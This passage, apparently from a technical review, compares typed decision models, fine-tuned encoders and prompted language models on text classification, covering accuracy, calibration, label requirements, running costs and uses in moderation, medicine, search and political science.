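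The effect of exposure is less clear for the two intent datasets. Kev's developers list Banking77 among its training data, and the smallest version, Kev-0.8B, went from 22.8 points behind Jev on CLINC-150 to 0.8 points ahead on Banking77. But Jev did worse on Banking77, and other models gained on it too. From CLINC-150 to Banking77, Kev-9B gained 9.1 points relative to Jev, compared with 7.4 for Nimble-9B, which has no reported exposure to either dataset. decider-2b gained 5.9 points, although its developers had trained it on CLINC-150 and not on Banking77. Exposure may therefore have helped the smallest model a lot and the larger one very little. It also helped much less than fine-tuning on Banking77 alone, since Kev-9B still trailed DeBERTa by 10 points there.

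Nobody outside TypeSafe can check Jev in this way, because its training data aren't public.

### Calibration before and after rescaling

The table gives the top-label ECE for the three datasets on which all the options can be compared.

| | CLINC-150, shipped | CLINC-150, rescaled | Banking77, shipped | GoEmotions, shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.110 |
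| Embeddings with regression | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| Jev | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.203 |
| Kev-9B | 0.377 | 0.046 | 0.243 | 0.092 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.173 |
| decider-2b | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.071 | 0.162 |
| Gemma-4-31B, readout | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, readout | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.225 |

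On CLINC-150, most of the models are too close to rank on calibration. With 600 requests in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 93% accuracy could show an ECE of up to about 0.026 by chance. The differences among DeBERTa, Jev and decider-2b are far smaller than that. The one large error, Kev-9B's 0.377, comes from a stored temperature that doesn't suit 150 options.

The differences are larger on the other two datasets, but they don't consistently favour one kind of model. On Banking77, DeBERTa has the lowest ECE in the table. On GoEmotions, decider-2b is better calibrated than DeBERTa, although it is 14 points less accurate. Jev's ECE is about twice DeBERTa's on GoEmotions and more than three times DeBERTa's on Banking77.

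On typed-decisions, Jev had the lowest ECE as shipped among the models that needed no labels, at 0.033, followed by Nimble-9B at 0.057, Kev-9B at 0.087 and decider-2b at 0.094. After rescaling, all four were between 0.026 and 0.047, and Nimble-9B had the lowest. Jev's advantage on these workflows therefore matters mainly to a team without labels for fitting a temperature.

The four social-science tasks show how far calibration can vary for a single model. Jev's shipped ECE was 0.251 when Rafe and Das pooled the tasks, and one temperature per task lowered it to 0.038. The errors on the separate tasks were larger:

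| Jev's ECE | Shipped | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 0.365 | 0.084 |
| Power | 0.247 | 0.069 |
| Emotion in posts | 0.314 | 0.073 |
| Politeness | 0.085 | 0.048 |
| All four pooled | 0.251 | 0.038 |

Across all the typed decision models, the rescaled ECE on a single task was between 0.031 and 0.105. The pooled figure is lower partly because errors in opposite directions cancel and partly because it is based on more items. With 500 items, a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy would show an ECE of about 0.055 by chance, compared with about 0.028 for the 2,000 pooled items. Chance could therefore explain part of the remaining error on each task, and perhaps most of it on politeness.

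When a model can barely tell the classes apart, the fitted temperature gives the options nearly equal probabilities, so a low ECE after rescaling doesn't mean the probabilities are useful.

### Two sets of probabilities from one language model

Gemma-4-31B chose the same option for nearly every item whether it wrote its probabilities or Rafe and Das read them from the option codes, but the two sets of probabilities were very different. On typed-decisions, the written probabilities had an ECE of 0.106. Those read from the codes had an ECE of 0.244, because they put nearly all the probability on one option in most cases. Rescaling lowered the two ECEs to 0.043 and 0.064.

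Qwen3.6-27B showed the opposite pattern on typed-decisions. Its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.126, against 0.061 for its readout. After rescaling, these fell to 0.063 and 0.029. On CLINC-150, the lower ECE of its stated probabilities (0.023, against 0.044 for the readout) is an artefact of the scoring. The parser rejected 160 replies, and every option in those replies got a probability of 1/150. A top answer with that probability is almost always wrong, which matches the probability it was given, so the rejected replies counted as well calibrated.

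*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared more ways of getting a probability, using 11 open models and five datasets with 3 to 151 labels each. The table's averages exclude the two smallest Llama models. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
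| Stated percentage, after the answer | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-step verbal scale, after the answer | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Share of ten samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Total probability of each label's name | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| The same, averaged over decision tokens | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Probability of single-letter codes | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |

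On the verbal scale, the model chose a phrase between "not at all confident" and "completely confident", which Cook and Song converted to a number between 20% and 100%. This scale gave the lowest ECE but a poor AUROC. Methods that use token probabilities had a much higher AUROC, so they are better at picking out the cases that a program should pass on. A team with some labels should usually prefer these methods, because it can reduce a high ECE by fitting a temperature but can do little about a low AUROC. Without labels, a team has to choose between the verbal scale's lower ECE and the higher AUROC of token probabilities.

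A decision token is one at which the permitted labels still allow more than one continuation. Cook and Song average the log-probabilities of only these tokens, so that labels with many tokens aren't at a disadvantage. If every label has m decision tokens, averaging divides each label's log-probability by m, which is the same as applying a temperature of m. This probably explains much of the drop in ECE from 0.223 to 0.185. The correction depends on how the labels split into tokens, so a temperature fitted on real labelled cases is a better choice when they are available.

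Cook and Song's models were almost six points less accurate with letter codes than with label names. But in Rafe and Das's test of Qwen3.5-9B, codes had worked far better than descriptions. Rafe and Das instructed the model to reply with a code, which may be why it gave the descriptions so little probability. It is therefore safest to score the options in the form specified in the prompt.

Cook and Song also tested Jev on the five datasets. Its average accuracy was 78.8%, with an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. Gemma-4-31B was slightly more accurate, at 80.2% when scored by label names, but had a lower AUROC (0.775) and a higher ECE (0.190). Qwen3.5-9B with its best method had a lower ECE than Jev (0.053) but was less accurate, at 75.1%. No combination of model and method beat Jev on both accuracy and AUROC. The comparison somewhat favours the open models, because Cook and Song used the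 test results to pick the best of more than 300 combinations.

### Do other datasets give the same ranking?

Iqbal and colleagues compared the same three kinds of model on five other test sets. The table gives macro-F1 followed by ECE. Qwen3.5-9B's probabilities come from a readout of letter codes.

| | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | Jev | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests (CLINC-150) | 0.980, 0.013 | 0.978, 0.007 | 0.955, 0.020 |
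| Home-assistant requests (HWU64) | 0.939, 0.030 | 0.908, 0.036 | 0.884, 0.078 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.870, 0.111 | 0.752, 0.095 | 0.749, 0.168 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.703, 0.141 | 0.514, 0.279 | 0.487, 0.340 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.971, 0.021 | 0.922, 0.042 | 0.903, 0.061 |

DeBERTa again had the highest score on all five, but Jev had the lower ECE on two. The two models nearly tied on CLINC-150, whereas DeBERTa led by four points in Rafe and Das's test, mostly because the number of options differed. Iqbal and colleagues offered only the 18 or 19 intents in the correct answer's group, while Rafe and Das offered all 150. In Rafe and Das's test, Jev's accuracy fell from 99.0% with 5 options to 97.5% with 20 and 91.3% with 150. A comparison with a short list of options can therefore overstate how well Jev would do on the full task.

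Jev's high ECE on the posts reflects its overconfidence. It had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 45.5% of them, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. DeBERTa was that confident on 54.1% of the posts, and 84.2% of those answers were right. A simple logistic regression on word counts had the lowest ECE, at 0.069, with a macro-F1 of 0.645.

Jev's answers also vary between identical requests. Iqbal and colleagues sent 500 items from each dataset to Jev four times. Jev gave the same top answer for at least 96.4% of the items in every dataset, but the probabilities differed by up to 0.29. The differences mostly averaged out, and the ECE changed by at most 0.012 between runs.

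*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* found that fine-tuned encoders were less well calibrated than typed decision models. On test data from the same source as the encoders' training data, two encoders had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.129 and 0.134, compared with 0.088 to 0.098 for three decision models. The encoders were more accurate, so the Brier scores did not differ significantly. On data from other sources, the encoders' ECEs rose to between 0.195 and 0.226, and their Brier scores were significantly worse than the decision models'. A fine-tuned classifier's advantage therefore depends on new cases resembling its training data.

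### Results with closed models

Studies that predate typed decision models also found that fine-tuned models outperform prompted ones. Cook and Song cite a 2024 paper by Bucher and Martini, which found that small fine-tuned language models significantly outperformed much larger prompted ones at classifying text. *Beyond the Hype* (Kokkodis, Demsyn-Jones and Raghavan, 2025) tested a classifier on embeddings that matched customers' descriptions of home projects to types of professional. The classifier's accuracy was 49.5% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best prompt, and its probabilities were well calibrated, while the scores from the prompts carried little information. Kokkodis and colleagues suggest that a company's own categories, such as the jobs a handyman can do, often differ from public usage, so a language model can't learn them from its training.

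These papers used language models that are now outdated, so the gaps they report may no longer hold. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the weakest of three fine-tuned models classified 72.9% of 2,000 conflict events correctly. The best commercial model, Gemini Flash, got 65.9% right with a simple prompt. The gap was much smaller in *NEPSEE* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the sentiment of Nepali sentences. With three classes, the best fine-tuned encoder had a macro-F1 of 0.877. Claude scored 0.019 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.015 to 0.051). Claude was given no labelled examples, but it read the sentences in batches, so it could compare each one with others.

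Neither result covers calibration, but Duan and colleagues measured it for two closed models on their JEVal benchmark. Their comparison included no trained classifiers. GPT-6 Luna answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Sol 79.9%, both slightly ahead of Jev. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.116 and 0.131, more than twice Jev's. The two models had to write their probabilities as text, which might have put them at a disadvantage. But when Denney and DiGiuseppe used GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on eight political science tasks, Jev was still better calibrated on all eight. Writing probabilities as text therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, at least for GPT-6 Luna.

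## How many labels and how much money does each option need?

A fine-tuned classifier is the most accurate option only when a team has enough labels to train it. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found that a small trained model needed between 30 and 9,000 labels to outperform a prompted one, depending on the task and the kind of prompt.

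They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted six general language models, including LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Some prompts contained only instructions, and others also contained labelled examples. For each of eight English datasets, they started with one label per class and gradually enlarged the training set. At each size they repeated the fine-tuning 100 times, each time with a new data split, a new choice of labelled examples and new random starting weights. They ran most of the prompted models 20 times.

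The first break-even point is the number of labels at which the encoder's average macro-F1 passes the prompted model's. The second, stricter point is the number at which the encoder's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. A team that will train only once or twice can use the second point to see how many labels make an unlucky result unlikely. The table gives both points for the best model of each kind, and "never" means that the encoder did not reach the point even with the full dataset.

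| Task | Classes | Labels to beat a plain prompt | The same, allowing for variance | Labels to beat a prompt with examples | The same, allowing for variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| Yes-no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
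| News topics | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| Question types | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| Assistant requests | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues put the average break-even point at 100 labels, which is optimistic for planning. The break-even points in the first column have a median of 195 labels and a mean of 680, and allowing for variance typically doubles or triples the number needed.

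The two-class tasks needed far more labels than the others, but the number of classes may not be the reason. Two of these tasks require comparing two texts, and general models already judge sentiment well. For a rare class such as fraud, the number of labelled frauds matters more than the total number of labels.

These break-even points are probably too low for today's language models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o mini. The comparison also tested every model with the same prompt, which Pecher and colleagues had tuned on Mistral-7B, and it measured only F1. Estienne and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned on a few dozen labels can choose well and still return poor probabilities, so a team needs more labels to recalibrate it.

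Pecher and colleagues also trained three of the general models on the task's labels. These models scored nearly as well with ten labels as with the full dataset. On film reviews, an encoder needed 20,000 labels to match the best of them. Training a large model may therefore be better than training a small one when labels are scarce.

### Swapping Jev into published papers

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan asked how often a typed decision model could replace an existing classifier. They screened 18,201 papers from four language-technology conferences and chose 24 by hand, 15 of them because they looked hard. They then replaced each paper's model with Jev and kept the paper's test data, label definitions and main measure. They took each question to Jev from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines and finalized it before running any test item.

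This gave 46 test sets. Jev counted as a replacement if it scored higher than the paper's method or at most 0.5 points lower. With a prompt alone, it managed this on 12 of the 46. On another 17 it fell short of the paper's method but kept up with a prompted LLM, and on the remaining 17 it fell short of both. (Where a paper had no prompted LLM, Jev had to reach 80% of the paper's score to be in the middle group.)

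| Test sets | Jev replaced the paper's method |
|---|---|
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |
| Method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| Method trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |

Jev's five wins on yes-or-no decisions, shown in the first row, were all against methods that hadn't learned from the paper's labels. In the sixth set, where the task is to decide whether a piece of life advice is safe, the paper's method had trained on the labels, and Jev lost by 18.1 points. Jev did replace four trained methods, but two of them had learned from only 5 or 50 examples per class, so it matched a method trained on a full set of labels only twice.

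The 0.5-point rule doesn't account for chance. When Šuppa and Kopčan tested the differences statistically, Jev was significantly better on 8 test sets and significantly worse on 30, and the results on the other 8 were inconclusive. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft fell in the same group as Jev on 37 to 41 of the 45 sets they ran, so the pattern isn't specific to one vendor. The most common cause of a shortfall was an annotation convention that can't be inferred from the label's name.

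### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan then took 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short and allowed each approach 500 training labels, plus between 376 and 1,000 more for choosing among versions. They measured the share of the gap that each approach closed:

gap closed = (new score − Jev's prompt-only score) / (paper's score − Jev's prompt-only score)

One task is to judge whether a tweet is for or against something. Jev scored 60.7 with a prompt and the paper's method scored 81.2, so a score of 77.0 closes 80% of the gap between them.

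| Approach | Labels | Cost to build | Median gap closed | Tasks on which it reached the paper's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, recalibrated | 400 | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev, recalibrated with optimised questions | 500 plus validation | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 plus validation | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 500 plus validation | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

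The optimised questions come from an automatic search:

1. The program starts with the original question and several that a language model wrote from the task's definition. It asks Jev all of them about 400 labelled examples.
2. For each question, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the correct label from Jev's probabilities, and scores the question by cross-validation.
3. A language model sees the four best questions and the eight examples with the worst predictions, and proposes 20 variants. The program tests these in the same way. It repeats this step for four rounds.
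4. The program combines the best questions into sets, compares the sets on the validation labels and keeps a new set only if it gains at least one point.

The search fits the regression before it scores a question, so a question can be useful even if Jev answers it wrongly. If Jev tends to give "after" a probability of about 0.6 when the annotators chose "vague", the regression can learn to map that probability to "vague". Fitting the regression first seems to be why the search works. GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser that scores a question by Jev's top answer, closed only 35% to 40% of the gap on eight of the tasks. A version of GEPA that fitted a correction before scoring, and could give Jev labelled examples, closed 66%, which was not significantly different from the new search's result.

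A search can also shorten a question. On a task about the order of two events in a news text, one optimised version cut the question from 1,030 tokens to 615 and raised the score from 54.4 to 62.4. On other tasks, the selected questions include eight labelled examples with every request, which makes each decision more expensive.

LoRA, the method Estienne and colleagues used to fine-tune smaller models, adds a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W:

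W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the number in W. Šuppa and Kopčan used this rank with α = 32 and trained the model to give the correct option's code a high probability. Training took about an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and needed up to 56 GiB of its memory.

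The LoRA result is the clearest of the four. The tuned Qwen3.8-27B was significantly better than the best encoder on nine tasks and than Jev with optimised questions on six. It was not significantly worse than either on any task. This fits Pecher and colleagues' finding that large models need few labels. The difference between 72% and 59% is much weaker evidence, because the interval around the 72% runs from 41% to 97%. The fine-tuned encoder also did badly on the event-order task, where its score ranged from 23.1 to 41.5 depending on the random seed. Without that task, the encoder and the optimised questions were equivalent to within two points.

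Even so, an encoder trained on 500 labels scored higher than Jev's plain prompt on 12 of the 13 tasks. Jev was already known to be weaker than a trained method on these tasks, so the result can't be generalized to other tasks.

Šuppa and Kopčan list other reasons for caution:

- They developed the search on eight of the 13 tasks and looked at the test scores while doing so. The other five, which they added by a fixed rule afterwards, also gave a median of 72%.
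- Three of the 13 tasks score the same set of essays. Without them, the four medians are 22%, 69%, 53% and 96%.
- They tuned the encoders only lightly and ran LoRA with a single random seed.
- With one exception, the trained methods and optimised questions beat a paper's own score only on test sets that Šuppa and Kopčan had to rebuild.
- They used only English data and didn't test whether any model had seen the datasets in training.

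They also didn't report how well calibrated the LoRA model or the optimised questions were, so a team that wants probabilities from either one has to check the calibration itself.

### What does a million decisions cost?

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared running costs on four public datasets. Three fine-tuned encoders ran on a rented Google server with two processor cores and no GPU, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran through their vendors' APIs. The table gives macro-F1, median response time and cost per million requests, with plain prompts for the language models. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, was the cheapest of the encoders.

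| | DistilBERT | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (full text) | 92.7, 0.23 s, $12 | 96.1, 0.34 s, $843 | 96.5, 1.31 s, $1,175 |
| Film reviews (single sentences) | 93.5, 0.10 s, $5 | 87.0, 0.38 s, $192 | 91.8, 1.39 s, $327 |
| News topics | 94.1, 0.11 s, $6 | 87.9, 0.41 s, $276 | 91.4, 1.43 s, $441 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4, 0.13 s, $7 | 96.1, 0.41 s, $463 | 98.8, 1.13 s, $752 |

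The language models cost 37 to 107 times as much as DistilBERT and were more accurate only on the full-length reviews. On those reviews, adding labelled examples to the prompt nearly doubled the cost and gained at most 0.05 points.

The figures in Valdes Gonzalez support the claim that encoders cost one to two orders of magnitude less than prompted language models, but not the claim that their response times are lower by the same amount. The largest gap between median response times is a factor of 14, and on full-length reviews GPT-4o answered faster than BERT and RoBERTa. Encoders had fewer very slow responses. On news topics, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 0.5 seconds with DistilBERT and more than 4.5 seconds with Claude.

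The comparison favours the encoders in two ways. They were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples, far more than most companies have, and their listed costs exclude training and idle time. At the same rates, running a server all month costs about $137. For a company that makes 100,000 decisions a month, that is $1,370 per million decisions, more than either language model cost with a plain prompt.

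Typed decision models have narrowed the gap in price. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per 1,000 items, or $50 per million, and Deußer and colleagues' bill works out at $26 per million. To put all the options side by side, suppose that

- each support ticket, with its question and options, takes 300 tokens;
- the prompted LLM is Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and writes 30 tokens of JSON, at the prices listed by the software developer Willison, $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens;
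- Jev costs $50 per million decisions;
- an encoder takes 0.2 seconds per ticket on Valdes Gonzalez's server and is always busy;
- the LoRA model handles ten tickets a second on a GPU that costs $3 an hour;
- a clerk labels one ticket a minute for $30 an hour, so a label costs $0.50.

| Option | Labels | Cost to build | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, prompt only | 0 | $0 | $675 |
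| Jev, prompt only | 0 | $0 | $50 |
| Jev, recalibrated | 100 | $50 | $50 |
| Jev, optimised questions | 1,000 | $502 | about $50, or more with examples in each request |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 1,000 | $501 | $11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 1,000 | $503 | $83 |

Labels make up more than 99% of the cost of building each trained option, so the GPU time and search fees hardly matter. Developers' time, which the table leaves out, could easily exceed both. The encoder saves enough to cover its $501 cost after about 750,000 decisions compared with Gemini, but only after about 13 million compared with Jev. The LoRA model's throughput is a guess, since Šuppa and Kopčan didn't measure response times.

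For many tasks, these sums are small compared with the cost of mistakes. If sending a ticket to the wrong team costs $10, a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy costs $50,000 per million tickets, which is more than any running cost in the table.

### What does it take to keep a system working?

A fine-tuned classifier is a file on the company's own server, so its probabilities for a given ticket stay the same until someone retrains it. Vendors can change a hosted model, its price or its availability. According to Willison, Google scheduled the prices of two larger Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on 1 December 2026. Under the assumptions above, that would raise the price of a million decisions by either model from $900 to $1,800. According to the hosting company Doubleword's *Models & Pricing*, a number of older models stopped accepting requests as of 30 October 2026, and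 customers should switch to the recommended replacements. A temperature or a set of per-class biases fitted to the old model may be wrong for its replacement.

Answers vary even without an announced change. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed, nearly all of them on low-confidence answers. This matters most for programs that treat low-confidence cases differently, because some of those cases will cross the threshold from one day to the next.

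A team can watch for larger changes without new labels by resending the same 500 old tickets every week. If 2.7% of top answers differ by chance, about 14 would differ each time, and more than 25 would suggest that the model itself had changed. With Jev, each check costs about three cents. The team should also compare the probabilities, since these can shift while the top answers stay the same. If they have shifted, the team needs perhaps 100 freshly labelled tickets to refit a temperature. At $0.50 each, those labels cost as much as a million decisions.

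A company that runs a model from open weights can keep one version for as long as it likes, so it doesn't have to recheck its corrections because a vendor changed the model. Cloudflare's *workers ai* page, for example, offers Clef as a hosted service but also links to its weights, which anyone can download and run under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company still has to check its corrections when the tickets change, as it would with its own classifier.

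A team that moves to another vendor may be able to reuse its optimised questions. Šuppa and Kopčan gave the questions they had optimised for Jev to other decision models and refitted only the regression and the choice among the question sets. Measured from each model's own prompt-only score, the questions closed 77% of the gap for Clef, 74% for Microsoft's model and only 43% for OpenAI's, compared with 75% for Jev in the same test. A team that keeps its labelled examples can run the same test on a new model before it switches.

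## What happens in moderation, medicine, search and social research?

People in these fields use a model's probabilities for different purposes, such as blocking messages, cutting off a list of search results or counting crashes. A calibration error that ruins one use can be harmless in another.

### Content moderation

Companies that run chatbots often add a guard model, which labels each user's prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe so that software can block the unsafe ones. Most guard models are language models fine-tuned for this task. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 datasets, using the option-probability readout on the two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The table gives the ECE of three of the models on users' prompts.

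| | OpenAI's moderation data | ToxicChat | XSTest | HarmBench | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.205 | 0.681 | 0.285 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.161 |
| WildGuard | 0.338 | 0.198 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.144 |

WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the six models tested on prompts, but the highest on OpenAI's data. Most of the models were overconfident, giving most of their answers a confidence above 0.9. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 0.681 on HarmBench, which contains harmful requests. If that error was all overconfidence, the model classified less than a third of the requests correctly.

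Good classification didn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts that attackers had disguised to get past a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 and an ECE of 0.349. A program that only blocks or allows prompts might work well with WildGuard's answers, but one that sends uncertain prompts to a person would send the wrong prompts or the wrong number of them.

Calibration on replies also depended on which chatbot wrote them. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies from Solar, another open model. Some of this variation may be chance, since the groups of replies were probably small. Even so, a company that replaces its chatbot should recheck its guard model's calibration, even if the guard model hasn't changed.

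Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for replies and contextual calibration worked best for prompts. Contextual calibration needs no labels, but it barely changes the ECE on tasks with 20 options. It may have helped in this study because, with only two options, dividing out a tendency towards "safe" adds a constant to the log-odds, as the intercept does in Platt scaling.

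Sorting hateful posts by type is harder than separating safe posts from unsafe ones. Ibrahim and Zaki, in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had models sort 498 posts into six types of implicit hate, such as incitement and threats. Jev had a macro-F1 of 0.439, compared with 0.597 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.625 for an encoder that other researchers had fine-tuned in 2023. But all of Jev's answers were valid labels, while many language models often failed to return one. Mistral Medium failed on 368 posts and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 266.

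Jev did badly at predicting which conversations would turn toxic. It flagged only 49 of the 250 that did, along with 13 of the 250 that didn't. Its expected calibration error was 0.302, so a moderator could not have relied on its probabilities to find the 201 it missed.

### Medicine

Medical researchers judge a risk model by its calibration slope and intercept, and by its net benefit at the threshold doctors would use. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of police crash reports, reviews this work and cites Van Calster and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that poorly calibrated algorithms can mislead doctors and harm patients.

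Studies have also tested models that extract facts from clinical notes. Models agreed well with experts on whether a radiology report showed that a disease had progressed, and on the presence and grade of side effects in cancer patients' notes. Agreement was lower for finer details of the side effects and for finer grades of complications after surgery. In one comparison, fine-tuned encoders classified overdose deaths better than decoder language models. Agreement with experts is not evidence that a model's probabilities are calibrated, so a hospital that wants to act on those probabilities has to check them separately.

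Mental health support is the clearest example of a model failing confidently. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's datasets has 498 replies from an online peer-support service, and Jev had to judge whether each reply explores the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. The three levels are equally common, but Jev answered "not at all" for 422 replies and recognised only 4 of the 166 with strong exploration. It gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those were right, compared with 37% of all its answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.538.

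A service that used Jev to find volunteers who need training would therefore flag almost everyone, and sorting by confidence wouldn't help. A larger language model wouldn't solve the problem either. The best of the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested had a macro-F1 of 0.314, compared with 0.269 for Jev and 0.716 for the encoder fine-tuned in 2023. The encoder probably did better because the annotators followed a specific definition of "exploring feelings", which a model can learn from labels but not from the names of the levels.

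### Search

A search engine has to rank the passages it finds and decide how many to return. Knowing the probability that each passage is relevant can help it decide how many. This number matters when a language model will read the passages, because irrelevant ones cost money and can make its answers worse. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared such probabilities with human judgments from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. The assessors grade passages from 0 to 3, and grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant.

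The comparison covers Jev, Cloudflare's Clef-flash, Perplexity's pplx-decider and FLAN-UL2, an older open language model. It also includes three cross-encoders, which are models trained to read a query and a passage together and return a score. Jev and the other decision models answered a Score question that included TREC's definitions of the four grades. Their probability of relevance is the sum of the probabilities they gave the top two grades.

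None of the seven models returned calibrated probabilities on the 2021 data. Only 66% of the passages to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. Jev returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 passages, and 158 of these answers were wrong. With the probability floor of one in a million that Zhuang and colleagues set, these 158 answers add 0.78 to Jev's average log loss, which was 1.315. That is about as much as FLAN-UL2's entire average log loss of 0.783.

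Zhuang and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling for each model on 2,257 labelled passages from 2019 and applied it unchanged to the 2021 data, which came from a new collection of texts. The last column of the table is for lists that the program cut off using the corrected probabilities.

| 2021 data | ECE as returned | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier score after Platt scaling | AUROC | F1 of the shortened lists |
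|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider (27B) | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.144 | 0.878 | 0.658 |
| Jev | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.861 | 0.638 |
| Clef-flash (9B) | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.172 | 0.836 | 0.593 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.248 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.831 | 0.567 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.291 | 0.121 | 0.177 | 0.811 | 0.566 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.359 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.823 | 0.530 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.503 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.766 | 0.517 |

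The correction roughly halved the ECE of most models. MiniLM went from by far the worst ECE to the third-best, but it still separated relevant from irrelevant passages poorly, so its Brier score remained among the highest. Jev and pplx-decider have the best corrected scores mainly because they discriminate better.

Correction also removed most of the effect of the question's wording. When Zhuang and colleagues asked Jev only whether a passage was relevant, without the assessors' definitions, its Brier score rose from 0.213 to 0.322. After Platt scaling for each version of the question, the scores were 0.147 with the definitions and 0.156 without them.

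The 2019 correction worked less well on four collections from other domains, including news and COVID-19 research. Jev's log loss fell from 1.044 to 0.654, but its Brier score rose from 0.197 to 0.214 and its ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. This may be partly because these collections count a grade of 1 as relevant. The correction lowers Jev's high probabilities to match a stricter standard, so it could lower them too much under a looser one, even if the texts were similar.

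To decide how many passages to return, the program estimates the F1 of each possible list. If a list of k passages contains TP relevant ones, out of R relevant passages in all, then

F1 = 2 × TP / (k + R)

TP and R are unknown, but the program can estimate both by adding up probabilities. Suppose a search finds five passages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 2.3. Returning only the first gives an estimated F1 of 2 × 0.9 / (1 + 2.3) = 0.55. Two passages give 0.74, three give 0.75 and four give 0.70, so the program returns three. For a query with many good passages, the same rule returns a longer list.

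With Jev's corrected probabilities, this rule had an average F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten passages. A single probability threshold tuned on the 2019 data did about as well, at 0.630. The rule has no threshold to tune, but it needed the same 2019 labels for Platt scaling. With Jev's uncorrected probabilities, which need no labels, its F1 was 0.618. Most of the gain over a fixed-length list therefore came from adapting the list to each query rather than from recalibration.

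### Political science

Political scientists use models to label texts too numerous for people to read. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated seven published studies with Jev, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, and compared the answers with those of human coders. The table gives one or two results from each study, and higher is better in every row.

| Task | Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
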